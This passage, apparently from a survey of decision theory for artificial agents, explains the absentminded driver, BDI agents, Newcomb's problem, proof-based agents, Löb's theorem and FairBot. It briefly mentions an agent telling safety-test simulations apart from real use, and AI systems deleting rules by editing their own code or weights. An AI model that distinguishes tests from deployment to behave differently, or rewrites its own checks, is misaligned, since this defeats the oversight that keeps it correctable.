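The first term applies if the driver is at the first exit, and the second applies if the driver is at the second. The total peaks at 1.8 when p = 1/3, compared with 1.6 when p = 2/3. The driver has learned nothing unexpected and wants the same things as before, but now seems to have a reason to exit more often. Yet a driver who used p = 1/3 on every trip would average only 1.

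The calculation combines the new probability with the 60% figure, which comes from the old probability. Recalculating the figure for each new policy doesn't solve the problem, because the calculation then settles at p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19, still less than 4/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein show that the conflict disappears if the driver at each exit acts as a separate decision-maker who takes the behaviour at the other exit as given. According to *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), the game theorist Robert Aumann and colleagues reason that the driver can't choose at both exits at once, because a driver who departs from the plan at the first exit will have forgotten doing so by the second.

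If the driver keeps to p = 2/3 at the other exit, driving on now is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Exiting now is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, which also averages 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

### When the plan and the act agree

This calculation follows CDT because it changes one act and holds the others fixed. It also uses generalised thirding, which weights each situation by how often the agent expects to be in it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Piccione and Rubinstein's general result that, when an agent faces the same choice several times without knowing which time it is, CDT with generalised thirding endorses every policy that is best in advance.

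The converse doesn't hold, because CDT can also endorse inferior policies. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. Always driving on is best because it leads to the motel. But a driver who always exits gets 1, and would get 0 by driving on just once and then taking the second exit. A driver following either policy therefore has no reason to change a single act. The truck's planner has the same problem when it considers only one replacement at a time, but unlike the forgetful driver, it can change two things at once.

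Policies that pass this test are called CDT equilibria, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) reports that every game with imperfect recall has one. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that they are the points where no small change to the policy raises its expected utility, to a first approximation. For the driver with the original payoffs, the slope of U is 4 − 6p, which is zero only at p = 2/3, so the equilibrium is also the best policy.

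In larger problems, finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Tewolde and colleagues tested several algorithms on 61 problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer finished only on tiny ones. Regret matching algorithms, which shift probability towards acts that would have done better, found equilibria much faster than standard gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude. Those equilibria were at least as good as the ones the gradient methods found.

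Designers may have reasons to build agents that forget. Tewolde and colleagues mention medical systems that delete patients' confidential records and agents that undergo safety tests in simulation. Such a test is informative only if the agent can't tell it from real use, so the agent must also forget whether it has been in a simulation before.

EDT can also agree with the advance plan, but it needs a different rule for beliefs. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe combining EDT with "generalised double halving". The driver reaches at least one exit on every trip, so reaching one gives no evidence about how the trip will go. If the driver also treats the choice of p as settling what happens at both exits, the value of choosing p is again 4p − 3p².

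Cooper and colleagues extend the causal approach to Newcomb's problem by supposing that the predictor simulates the agent. The agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real chooser. A predictor with 90% accuracy could simulate the agent 80% of the time and otherwise guess at random. By generalised thirding, the agent is then the simulation with probability 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. Taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation, and costs the agent $1,000 if it is the real chooser. CDT therefore favours taking one box by about $444,000.

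The method doesn't require an actual simulation, but the predictor's response must change smoothly with the agent's probability of taking one box. Cooper and colleagues show that if the response can jump, for example because the predictor fills the box only when that probability is exactly 1, no reasonable rule for the agent's beliefs about where it is will always make CDT agree with the best advance policy.

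## Agents built from beliefs, desires and intentions

Pollock's planner follows its current master plan and looks for improvements whenever it has time. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent also follows plans it has adopted, but its designers try to stop it from constantly reconsidering them. Its beliefs describe the world, its desires are the states it should bring about, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. The design specifies a good deal about how the agent keeps and drops plans but very little about how it chooses them, so two BDI agents can choose plans by quite different rules.

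### The loop and the reason for it

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in a 1987 book that an intention is more than a strong desire, because it commits a person to acting and shapes what they think about next. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) gives the example of a lecturer who is due to speak in Amsterdam tomorrow. Once the lecturer intends to drive there, they have no reason to keep studying train timetables. On Bratman's account, people drop an intention when they have achieved it, when they believe it is impossible, or when they give up a larger intention that it served.

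Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this account into a design for machines. The longer an agent spends working out the best act, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. Plans reduce this work in two ways. An unfinished plan gives the agent a narrow problem to solve. For example, an agent that has decided to read a certain book only has to work out whether to borrow or buy it. Plans also act as a filter, letting the agent discard any option that conflicts with its intentions before weighing it up.

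Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, wrote the design as a program that repeats one loop. With the updating of beliefs written out as a separate step, each cycle goes like this:

1. Update the beliefs to take account of new events.
2. Generate the options that are now available.
3. Deliberate, which means selecting some of those options.
4. Commit to the selected options by adding them to the intentions.
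5. Act, by carrying out the next step of an intention.
6. Reconsider, by dropping any intention that has succeeded or become impossible.

In the delivery problem, when a parcel arrives, the machine generates two options, route A and route B. It selects one, commits to it and sets off. On later cycles it continues along that route without comparing the two again.

The agent's decision rule belongs in step 3, where the program calls a procedure named "deliberate". That procedure could be anything that picks from a list, including a language model that reads the options and names one. The agent follows whatever rule the procedure implements.

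### House or Senate

*Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) shows that agents can use different decision rules to form intentions. Its agent draws up a decision tree, applies a "deliberation function" to it and adopts the result as an intention. The function works backwards from the final outcomes, and each point where the agent has a choice gets the value of its best branch. The maximin and expected-value versions of the function differ only at points decided by chance, where maximin takes the value of the worst branch and expected value takes the probability-weighted average.

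In their example, a member of the US House of Representatives can either stand for re-election, which they are sure to win, or stand for the Senate. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300, keeping the House seat 200, and losing the Senate race 100. The politician can first hold an opinion poll on the switch, and there is a 0.42 chance that the result will be in favour.

The maximin function selects the House, with or without a poll, because its worst case is 200 and the Senate's is 100. The expected-value function selects the conditional plan of holding the poll, then standing for the Senate if the answer is yes and for the House if it is no.

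If p is the chance of winning the Senate race, standing for the Senate is worth 100 + 200p on average, which is more than 200 when p is above one half. So the conditional plan is best when p is above one half after a "yes" and below one half after a "no". Suppose that p is 2/3 after a "yes" and 1/4 after a "no".

| Possible world | Probability | House | Senate | Follow the poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
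| Poll says yes, Senate race winnable | 0.28 | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Poll says yes, Senate race lost | 0.14 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Poll says no, Senate race winnable | 0.145 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Poll says no, Senate race lost | 0.435 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| **Worst case** | | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| **Expected value** | | 200 | 185 | 214 |

The rows of this table show how Rao and Georgeff connect decision trees to beliefs, desires and intentions. Their procedure removes the chance points from the tree one at a time and copies the tree for each possible outcome. Each copy is a possible world that contains only the agent's choices, with a probability and a payoff for each path. The agent's beliefs cover all the paths in every world, including retirement from politics. Its goals leave out the paths it doesn't take seriously, such as retirement, and its intentions keep only the paths that the deliberation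 function selected.

The expected value of a plan is then its average payoff over the worlds, as in Poole's logic. The agent still has to choose one plan for all the worlds it can't tell apart. Picking the best path in each world separately would have the politician stand for the Senate exactly when the race is winnable, but the politician can't carry out that plan without knowing whether it is.

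Rao and Georgeff also conclude that maximin produces unconditional intentions, because their maximin function follows only the worst branch at each chance point. This works for the politician, who should stand for the House whatever the poll says. But it would fail for Green's machine, which ends up at either b or c and needs a different act at each. Both branches can reach the goal, so they tie for worst, and the function returns "i then j" and "i then k", neither of which is guaranteed to reach the goal. A maximin agent therefore sometimes needs a conditional plan too, and strong planners can produce one.

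### Beliefs without degrees

Designers often don't have the probabilities and payoffs that this method needs. In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff therefore reduce these to yes or no, so that the agent either believes something or doesn't, and either desires it or doesn't. The resulting logic can describe how beliefs, desires and intentions relate to each other and change over time, which the decision tree does not do.

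The reduction removes the information that an expected-value rule uses. After a "yes" in the poll, the politician believes only that winning and losing are both possible, with no odds attached. If the chance of winning fell from 2/3 to 1/3, standing for the Senate would be worth 167 instead of 233, and an expected-value agent would choose the House, but the yes-or-no beliefs would stay the same. Raising the value of the House seat to 280 would also make that agent choose the House without changing those beliefs.

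In the delivery problem, the logic can make an agent choose as a strong planner would. In Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), an agent intends something only if it is true in all the worlds that represent the agent's intentions, and every world the agent believes possible must have a counterpart among them. The agent believes it possible that route B loses the parcel, even though the probability is only 0.05. An agent that intends both to deliver the parcel and to take one particular route must therefore intend route A. If the designer treats the 0.05 as "not believed possible", the agent believes both routes are certain to succeed, and it needs a further desire to save money before it has any reason to prefer B. The agent's choice therefore depends on which outcomes the designer counts as possible, much as it did for the goal planner with an almost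 perfect predictor.

### What working interpreters do

Most running BDI systems don't prove theorems in this logic. As Rao and Georgeff explain, theorem proving could take unlimited time, and the agent has to react before its information goes out of date. Their practical system stores simple facts about the present and a library of plans people have written in advance. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition that must hold before the agent can use it, and a body of acts and subgoals.

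AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents, works the same way. When an event occurs, the interpreter collects the plans with a matching trigger and keeps those whose conditions are true. If several plans remain, the widely used interpreter Jason by default runs the one that comes first in the program file.

This default is a form of satisficing, since the interpreter takes the first plan whose condition holds and doesn't compare outcomes. If a delivery agent has plans for routes A and B and both conditions hold, it takes the route whose plan the programmer wrote first. Its behaviour reflects the programmer's rule of choice if the programmer ordered the plans deliberately, but they may just be in the order they came to mind. Jason also lets programmers replace the default with their own selection functions in Java, so the same agent could maximise expected utility if given suitable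 code, probabilities and utilities.

BDI languages also specify what happens when a plan fails. *An AgentSpeak Meta-interpreter and Its Applications* describes a cycle in which the agent keeps trying other usable plans until one succeeds or none is left. Jason instead removes the failed plan and looks for a recovery plan the programmer wrote for the plan's goal. If it finds none for that goal or for any larger goal the plan served, it discards the whole intention and prints a warning.

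Suppose again that a failed trip on route B returns the parcel to the depot. An agent that tries B first, and A if B fails, earns 18 with probability 0.95 and 8 with probability 0.05, an average of 17.5. That is close to the average of 17.89 it would earn by repeating route B until it succeeded. The interpreter achieves this without using any probabilities. If the plans are in the opposite order, the agent takes route A, which always succeeds, and earns 10.

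Designers can also optimise the plans in an agent's library in advance. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport in 1995, with up to seventy or eighty agents running at once. An aircraft can often reach the runway on time in many ways, such as flying low at full speed, but the library contained only the trajectories that used the least fuel. The aircraft agents therefore didn't have to weigh fuel against anything when they chose a plan.

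### How long to keep an intention

BDI theory is much more detailed about when an agent should give up a plan. Rao and Georgeff define three commitment strategies in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*.

| Strategy | The agent keeps an intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible |
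| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has success as a goal |

They also assume that no agent holds an intention forever. From this they prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded. Proving that it will actually succeed requires the further assumption that its beliefs are true. If a flood closes the only road, a blindly committed delivery agent can satisfy both rules only by wrongly believing that it has delivered the parcel.

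None of the three strategies makes an agent switch to a better plan. Suppose the machine has committed to route A and then, before leaving, learns about route B, which is worth 7 more. Route A is still possible and the machine still has it as a goal, so even the open-minded agent keeps to it. Pollock's planner would switch as soon as it considered the replacement.

Bratman and colleagues allow for such cases with an override, a set of conditions under which the agent weighs up an option that conflicts with a plan. They call an agent cautious when a conflicting option triggers the override, and bold when it doesn't. Their example is Rosie, a robot that brings a new picture tube to repair a computer display and finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Reconsidering is worthwhile here, because adjusting the contrast is much cheaper than replacing the tube. In another version, the old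 tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie weighs the two options and finds that a repair is slightly better, but would have done better overall by replacing the tube at once and moving on to the next job.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) tested such strategies in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear at random. An agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. It can see the whole grid instantly, but it plans a route to only one hole at a time, and the world keeps changing while it plans. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it makes another, while a cautious agent reconsiders after every step.

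Bold agents did better than cautious ones when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. They did worse when the world changed quickly, because they kept heading for holes that had disappeared and ignored new ones nearby. Performance also depended on how much the agent knew and how reliably its actions worked.

### BDI agents and Markov decision processes

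Simari and Parsons (2004), in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to find out how far bold and cautious agents fall short of the best possible behaviour, which comparing them with each other doesn't show. They treated Tileworld as a Markov decision process and computed a policy that maximises expected reward.

The difficulty is the number of states. On an n × n grid, the agent can be on any of n² squares, and each square may or may not have a hole, so there are n² × 2^(n²) states. A 4 × 4 grid has about a million, a 5 × 5 grid about 839 million, and a 10 × 10 grid about 10³². Simari and Parsons put the practical limit at 4 × 4 or 5 × 5, so they used approximations for anything larger. One approximation included only the nearest one, two or three holes. Another joined the solutions for four overlapping 4 × 4 grids into a 7 × 7 window that moved with the agent.

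The best approximation reached a larger share of the holes than the BDI agent did on a 7 × 7 grid, even when replanning took the BDI agent no time. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did at least as well however fast the world changed, and far better when it changed slowly.

Some of the difference on the larger grid is because the BDI agent saw the whole grid, while the moving window covered only three squares in each direction. The experiment shows that an agent with a full view and a rule that takes little computation can beat one that maximises expected reward using an oversimplified model. The agents' views differed, so the result doesn't establish that committing to a plan is a better rule than maximising expected reward.

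In a later paper, *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (2006), Simari and Parsons compare the two designs mathematically. They consider a BDI agent that always selects the intention with the highest expected utility, and then the plan with the highest expected utility for achieving it. They prove that each act in the plan is the one an optimal policy would choose in that state, provided both methods break ties the same way. They conclude that the BDI design is "not inherently sub-optimal".

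The proof assumes most of its conclusion, because both parts of the agent already maximise expected utility. It also covers only the states the agent expects to pass through, not those it reaches when something goes wrong. But Simari and Parsons do show that ordinary BDI agents fall short because they pick a goal before working out how to reach it. For example, one parcel might be worth 20 and cost 15 to deliver, while another is worth 12 and costs 1. An agent that picks the more valuable parcel before planning gains 5, while one that compares complete plans gains 11.

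They also show how to turn plans into a policy. The method assigns rising values to the acts along each planned path, then uses the standard algorithm for solving the Bellman equation to fill in values for the states off the path, so an agent that strays will head back towards its plan. The policy reproduces the original plans, including their mistakes, but a designer can build it when the full problem is too large to solve.

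### Whether commitment departs from expected utility

Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their air-traffic system doesn't follow classical decision theory. The agent that decides the order of landings keeps to its schedule until every aircraft has landed, or until it no longer believes that the next one can arrive on time. If the wind changes, a different order might save fuel or time. An expected-utility maximiser with unlimited computing power would work out the whole sequence again, but this agent keeps the old schedule as long as it is still achievable.

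The usual reply is that thinking has a cost too. Suppose reconsidering a plan costs c, leads to a change with probability q, and gains g on average when it does. Reconsidering is then worthwhile only if

q × g > c.

Boella rebuilds the BDI design so that an agent stops to reconsider its plan only when doing so has higher expected utility than keeping to it. If a delivery machine following route A would lose 1 unit of utility by stopping to look for something better, and an improvement would be worth 7, it should stop only if the chance of finding one is above 1/7. The design uses a decision-theoretic planner and a separate module that controls how long the planner runs. The aim is the best solution after subtracting the utility lost by computing it.

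This reply shows that some commitment can maximise expected utility, but not that any particular BDI agent has the right amount. The agent would need to know q and g before deciding whether to think, and estimating them also takes thought. Bratman and colleagues point out that no override could be perfect. An override that triggered reconsideration exactly when it would lead to a worthwhile change would already have done the deliberating, so the agent might as well adopt the new option straight away.

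In practice, the designer estimates q and g in advance for the situations the agent is likely to meet, and builds the resulting policy into the override. The designer is therefore using expected utility to rank policies for when the agent should reconsider. Kinny and Georgeff's results suggest that such a policy will be wrong whenever the world changes much faster or more slowly than the designer expected. Saving computation also can't justify blind commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps following its plan after learning that the plan can't work, even though dropping it would take hardly any thought.

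### Newcomb's problem for a BDI agent

In Rao and Georgeff's model, possible worlds differ in how chance turns out, and the agent's choices are paths within each world. If the chance outcomes in Newcomb's problem are "the closed box is full" and "the closed box is empty", each world has the same probability whichever path the agent takes. An expected-value agent then takes both boxes, as CDT recommends, and so does a maximin agent.

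A modeller could instead draw a separate chance point after each choice, with a 0.9 chance that the box is full after the agent takes one box and a 0.1 chance after it takes both. "Full" then has two probabilities, so the modeller has to split it into two statements about what the box would hold, one if the agent took one box and the other if it took both. The procedure multiplies their probabilities and produces four worlds.

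| Possible world | Probability | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full whichever the agent takes | 0.09 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Full only if the agent takes one | 0.81 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Full only if the agent takes both | 0.01 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty whichever the agent takes | 0.09 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Expected value** | | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The agent now takes one box, although the worlds still have the same probabilities for every act and the expected-value function hasn't changed. As with Buridan's triggers, the evidential reasoning comes from the modeller's description. An AgentSpeak agent with no probabilities would take whichever option came first in its program file.

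A BDI agent can also form its intention before the predictor makes its forecast. If the predictor reads the agent's stored intentions and code, a lasting intention to take one box helps cause the forecast that the agent will do so. Even an agent that follows causal decision theory then has a reason to form that intention, just as it had a reason to sign the contract that fined it for taking both boxes.

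Once the boxes are in place, a causal agent that reconsiders its plan to take one box will switch to taking both. A predictor that has read the agent's code will usually have foreseen the switch and left the closed box empty. A single-minded agent doesn't switch, since taking one box is still possible, and it usually finds the million. Its commitment is an advantage even if reconsidering takes no time or computation.

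## Agents that prove what their own choice implies

A proof-based agent can read its own program and the program that computes its payoff. For each act a, it searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I do a, the payoff is u", and then takes the act with the highest proved payoff. Green's theorem prover also acted on proofs, but it proved that a plan would reach a goal, using axioms that didn't describe the prover itself.

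These agents are theoretical because searching through proofs takes far too long in practice. Their advantage is that a mathematician can prove what they will do.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

*What a reduction of "could" could look like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an early agent of this kind and turns Newcomb's problem into a short program. Let A be the agent's output (1 for taking one box, 2 for taking both) and let U be the payoff in dollars.

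1. Put $1,000 in the open box.
2. Run the agent's code. If A = 1, put $1,000,000 in the closed box. Otherwise leave it empty.
3. Run the agent's code again. If A = 1, pay out the closed box. Otherwise pay out both boxes.

Step 2 is the predictor and step 3 is the actual choice. Both run the same code, so two sentences have short proofs:

A = 1 → U = 1,000,000

A = 2 → U = 1,000

The agent can prove both from the world program alone, by putting the same value of A into steps 2 and 3. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length, finds that the highest proved payoff is $1,000,000, and takes one box.

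The second sentence has a false premise, since this agent never takes both boxes, and in logic a false premise implies anything. Even so, the highest payoff the agent proves is always the payoff it gets, as long as its axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only truths. If it proved "A = 2 → U = 5,000,000", for example, it would take both boxes and receive $1,000. The premise would then be true and the conclusion false, which can't happen if the axioms are sound.

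The predictor can run a program written differently from the agent's, as long as the agent can prove that the two programs give the same output. But if the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's age and education, the forecast doesn't depend on A. If such a predictor leaves the closed box empty, the agent can prove that taking one box pays $0 and taking both pays $1,000, so it takes both.

Chance is a problem for this design. In the delivery problem, route B yields 18 or −2, and the agent can't prove that it will get either amount. The only payoff it can prove is 10 for route A, so it takes A, as a strong planner would. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) suggests letting the world program compute the agent's expected utility. The agent can then prove that route B is worth 17, and takes it. Because the world program does the averaging, whoever writes it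 decides whether the agent maximises expected utility.

### Implication, conditioning and intervening

Logical implication, like conditioning and intervening, is a way to fill the gap in Savage's formula. In Newcomb's problem, conditioning on the act changes the forecast, but intervening on it doesn't. Implication also changes the forecast, because the premise "A = 2" is about a program's output, which steps 2 and 3 both use.

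In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair illustrates the difference with two calculators, one built by Mayan engineers and the other in Song Dynasty China. Both multiply 758,439 by 990,452. Someone who knows that both work but doesn't know the product gives each a one-half probability of showing an odd third digit. In an ordinary causal model, the outputs are independent once the states of the machines are known, so seeing an odd digit on one wrongly leaves the probability for the other at one half, even though the answers must match.

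Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed adding a node for the product itself, with arrows to both outputs. His timeless decision theory adds a similar node for the agent's own algorithm and then intervenes on it. To draw the arrows, a modeller has to recognise every copy of the algorithm in the world. A proof-based agent relies on its proof search to find these connections instead.

| Way of supposing an act | Does the forecast change? | Choice | Weak point |
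|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning (EDT) | yes | one box | undefined for an act with probability 0 |
| Intervening on the act (CDT) | no | both boxes | treats copies of the agent as independent |
| Intervening on the algorithm's output | yes | one box | someone must identify every copy |
| Logical implication | yes | one box | a false premise implies any payoff |

The first and last weak points are closely related. An agent that is certain it will take one box gives "I take both" a probability of 0, so computing a probability conditional on taking both would mean dividing by zero. If the agent uses implication instead, "I take both" implies every possible outcome, because a false statement implies anything.

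Subjective implication decision theory applies the same idea to an agent that has beliefs about the world instead of a complete program for the world. The agent believes that it runs on a certain computer, and works out what each choice would imply given its beliefs. In one version of the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent gets 10 if its twin cooperates, plus 1 if its own computer defects. It believes that the twin's computer has the same initial state and dynamics as its own, so "I cooperate" implies a payoff of 10 and "I defect" implies a payoff of 1. It therefore cooperates, as an EDT agent would.

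### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that wants as much money as possible chooses between $5 and $10. It should take the $10, but a proof-based agent can take the $5 without making a logical mistake.

The problem starts with the arrow in "A = 10 → U = 0", where A is now the bill the agent takes. In formal logic, a sentence of this form is false only if its first half is true and its second half is false. If the agent takes the $5, "A = 10" is false, so "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true. "If I take the $10, I get a million dollars" is true for the same reason.

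A true sentence does no harm unless the agent can prove it. Here a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 comes in. It applies to Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. Let □φ stand for "PA has a proof of φ". Löb's theorem is:

if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In words, if PA can prove that a proof of φ would make φ true, then PA can prove φ.

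*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, applies the theorem to a simple agent. The agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one payoff and taking the $10 leads to a lower one. If it finds such a proof it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10 by default. Let φ be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

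The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that PA has a proof of φ.
2. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of φ is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
5. A proof of φ would therefore make φ true. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.
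7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The sentence about the $10 is called a spurious counterfactual. More thinking doesn't correct it, because the agent's choice makes it true.

This agent is biased because it has a default and acts only on proofs that favour the $5. The agent from the LessWrong post is safer. It collects every proof up to its length limit and takes the highest payoff, so it acts on "A = 10 → U = 10" even if it has also proved "A = 10 → U = 0". But it has to find the proof of the first statement within the limit. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a world program that does a long calculation before paying the $10. This lengthens the natural proof about the $10 but barely affects the spurious proof, which can ignore that part of the program.

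The same post describes an agent that acts on any valid proof it receives. A malicious helper can search for a proof that the $5 is best, and by Löb's theorem it will find one, so checking that a proof is valid doesn't protect the agent from a bad choice.

### Repairs and their costs

One repair removes the length limit, which is an arbitrary number that the designer can't work out from the world program alone. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given sentence has a proof. The agent also follows a rule that Slepnev credits to Vladimir Nesov, known as "playing chicken with the universe":

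1. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some act a, take a immediately.
2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for each act.
3. Take the act with the highest payoff.

If PA proved "A ≠ 10", the agent would take the $10 and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, it never proves "A ≠ 10". PA does prove "A = 10 → U = 10", so if it also proved "A = 10 → U = 0", it would prove "A ≠ 10", which it can't. The only provable payoff for taking the $10 is therefore the right one. The same argument shows that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

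The main drawback is that the agent needs a halting oracle, which no computer can run. The agent also gives up if some act has no provable payoff. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, adds that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its code. That possible deletion matters because, according to Demski in *Understanding Trust*, powerful AI systems may gain access to their own source code or neural weights and modify themselves.

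Another repair controls the order of the search. Benson-Tilsen considers an agent with a list of possible payoffs for each act. The agent goes down each list, keeps the first payoff it can prove, and then takes the act with the highest kept payoff. Its choice depends only on the true payoffs and the first entry on each list. In the five-and-ten problem, ignoring ties, it takes the $5 exactly when the first entry for the $10 is below both 5 and the first entry for the $5.

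For example, suppose the list for the $10 starts with 0 and the list for the $5 starts with 5. If PA proved "A ≠ 10", it would also prove every sentence starting "A = 10 →", so the agent would keep 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and take the $5. A proof of "A ≠ 10" would therefore make "A ≠ 10" true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves it, and the agent takes the $5. If both lists start with 10, the highest payoff available, the agent takes the $10.

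Benson-Tilsen proves that starting every list with the highest possible payoff is the only search order that guarantees the best choice in every world of this kind. If there is no highest payoff, the agent can put an imaginary infinite payoff first, which amounts to playing chicken. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm also searches from the best outcome down. It needs a ranked list of outcomes and still uses a halting oracle.

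An agent that searches for short proofs first doesn't need an oracle, and this approach works in the simplest version of the problem. It fails when the world program is hard to predict, because the spurious proof can then be shorter. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a different failure, in which act 2 yields 5, and act 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes act 1 only if PA proves that act 1 yields 10.

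Mathematicians generally believe that PA is consistent, so act 1 looks better. But if PA proved that act 1 pays 10, it could also prove that the agent takes act 1 and gets 10, and therefore that PA is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the agent takes act 2. The agent would take act 1 only if PA were inconsistent, and act 1 would then pay 0. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0". That sentence is misleading, but PA doesn't prove it by proving its premise false, because PA can't prove that the agent won't take act 1.

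Some people suggest making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, since no machine is perfectly reliable. This avoids dividing by zero, but the resulting beliefs can still be unreasonable. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because a damaged agent does many things badly, so it keeps going left. Making the agent try each act occasionally gives it real evidence, but the agent needs many similar problems to learn from and must make some bad choices on purpose.

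### FairBot and PrudentBot

Löb's theorem can also help agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A proof-based agent playing an exact copy of itself can prove that cooperating gets it 2 and defecting gets it 1, so it cooperates. Cooperation is harder when the players are different programs that can read each other's code.

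The simplest solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two such programs form a program equilibrium, meaning neither player would gain by submitting a different program. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, since adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the two programs defect against each other. Running the opponent's code to see what it does doesn't work either, because two programs that do this will simulate each other forever.

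In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use proofs instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Mutual defection might seem as likely, because each waits for a proof that the other cooperates. Let X be "the first FairBot cooperates" and Y be "the second FairBot cooperates".

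1. From the two programs, PA proves □X → Y and □Y → X.
2. A proof of "X and Y" would contain a proof of X and a proof of Y.
3. So PA proves □(X and Y) → (X and Y).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "X and Y".

Both programs find proofs and cooperate. The argument doesn't require identical code, and the two FairBots can even be in different programming languages.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 where it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot adds a second condition. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and a stronger system, PA+1, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

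PrudentBot needs PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists would amount to proving that PA is consistent, which PA+1 can do but PA can't.

The table gives the payoff to the program in each row.

| Program | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
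|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three against each opponent here, but no program does best against every opponent. For any program, someone can write an opponent that defects only against that program. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

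FairBot and PrudentBot follow fixed rules that their designers wrote for the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither agent compares payoffs itself, so neither follows a standard decision theory in the strong sense. If the payoffs changed so that exploiting an opponent was worse for PrudentBot than cooperating, it would still defect against CooperateBot.

To be runnable, a FairBot has to limit the length of the proofs it searches for. Barasz and colleagues note that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length. The 2016 paper develops such a version for agents with bounded resources. The searches may still be impractically long, and each player needs a reliable copy of the other's code.

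Work on multi-agent learning has since taken up the idea. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats FairBot as a policy that takes the other player's policy as input, and shows that a pair of FairBots is an equilibrium. The two cooperate by Löb's theorem. A player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot gets a payoff of at most 1, because FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects as well.

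### Updateless and functional decision theory

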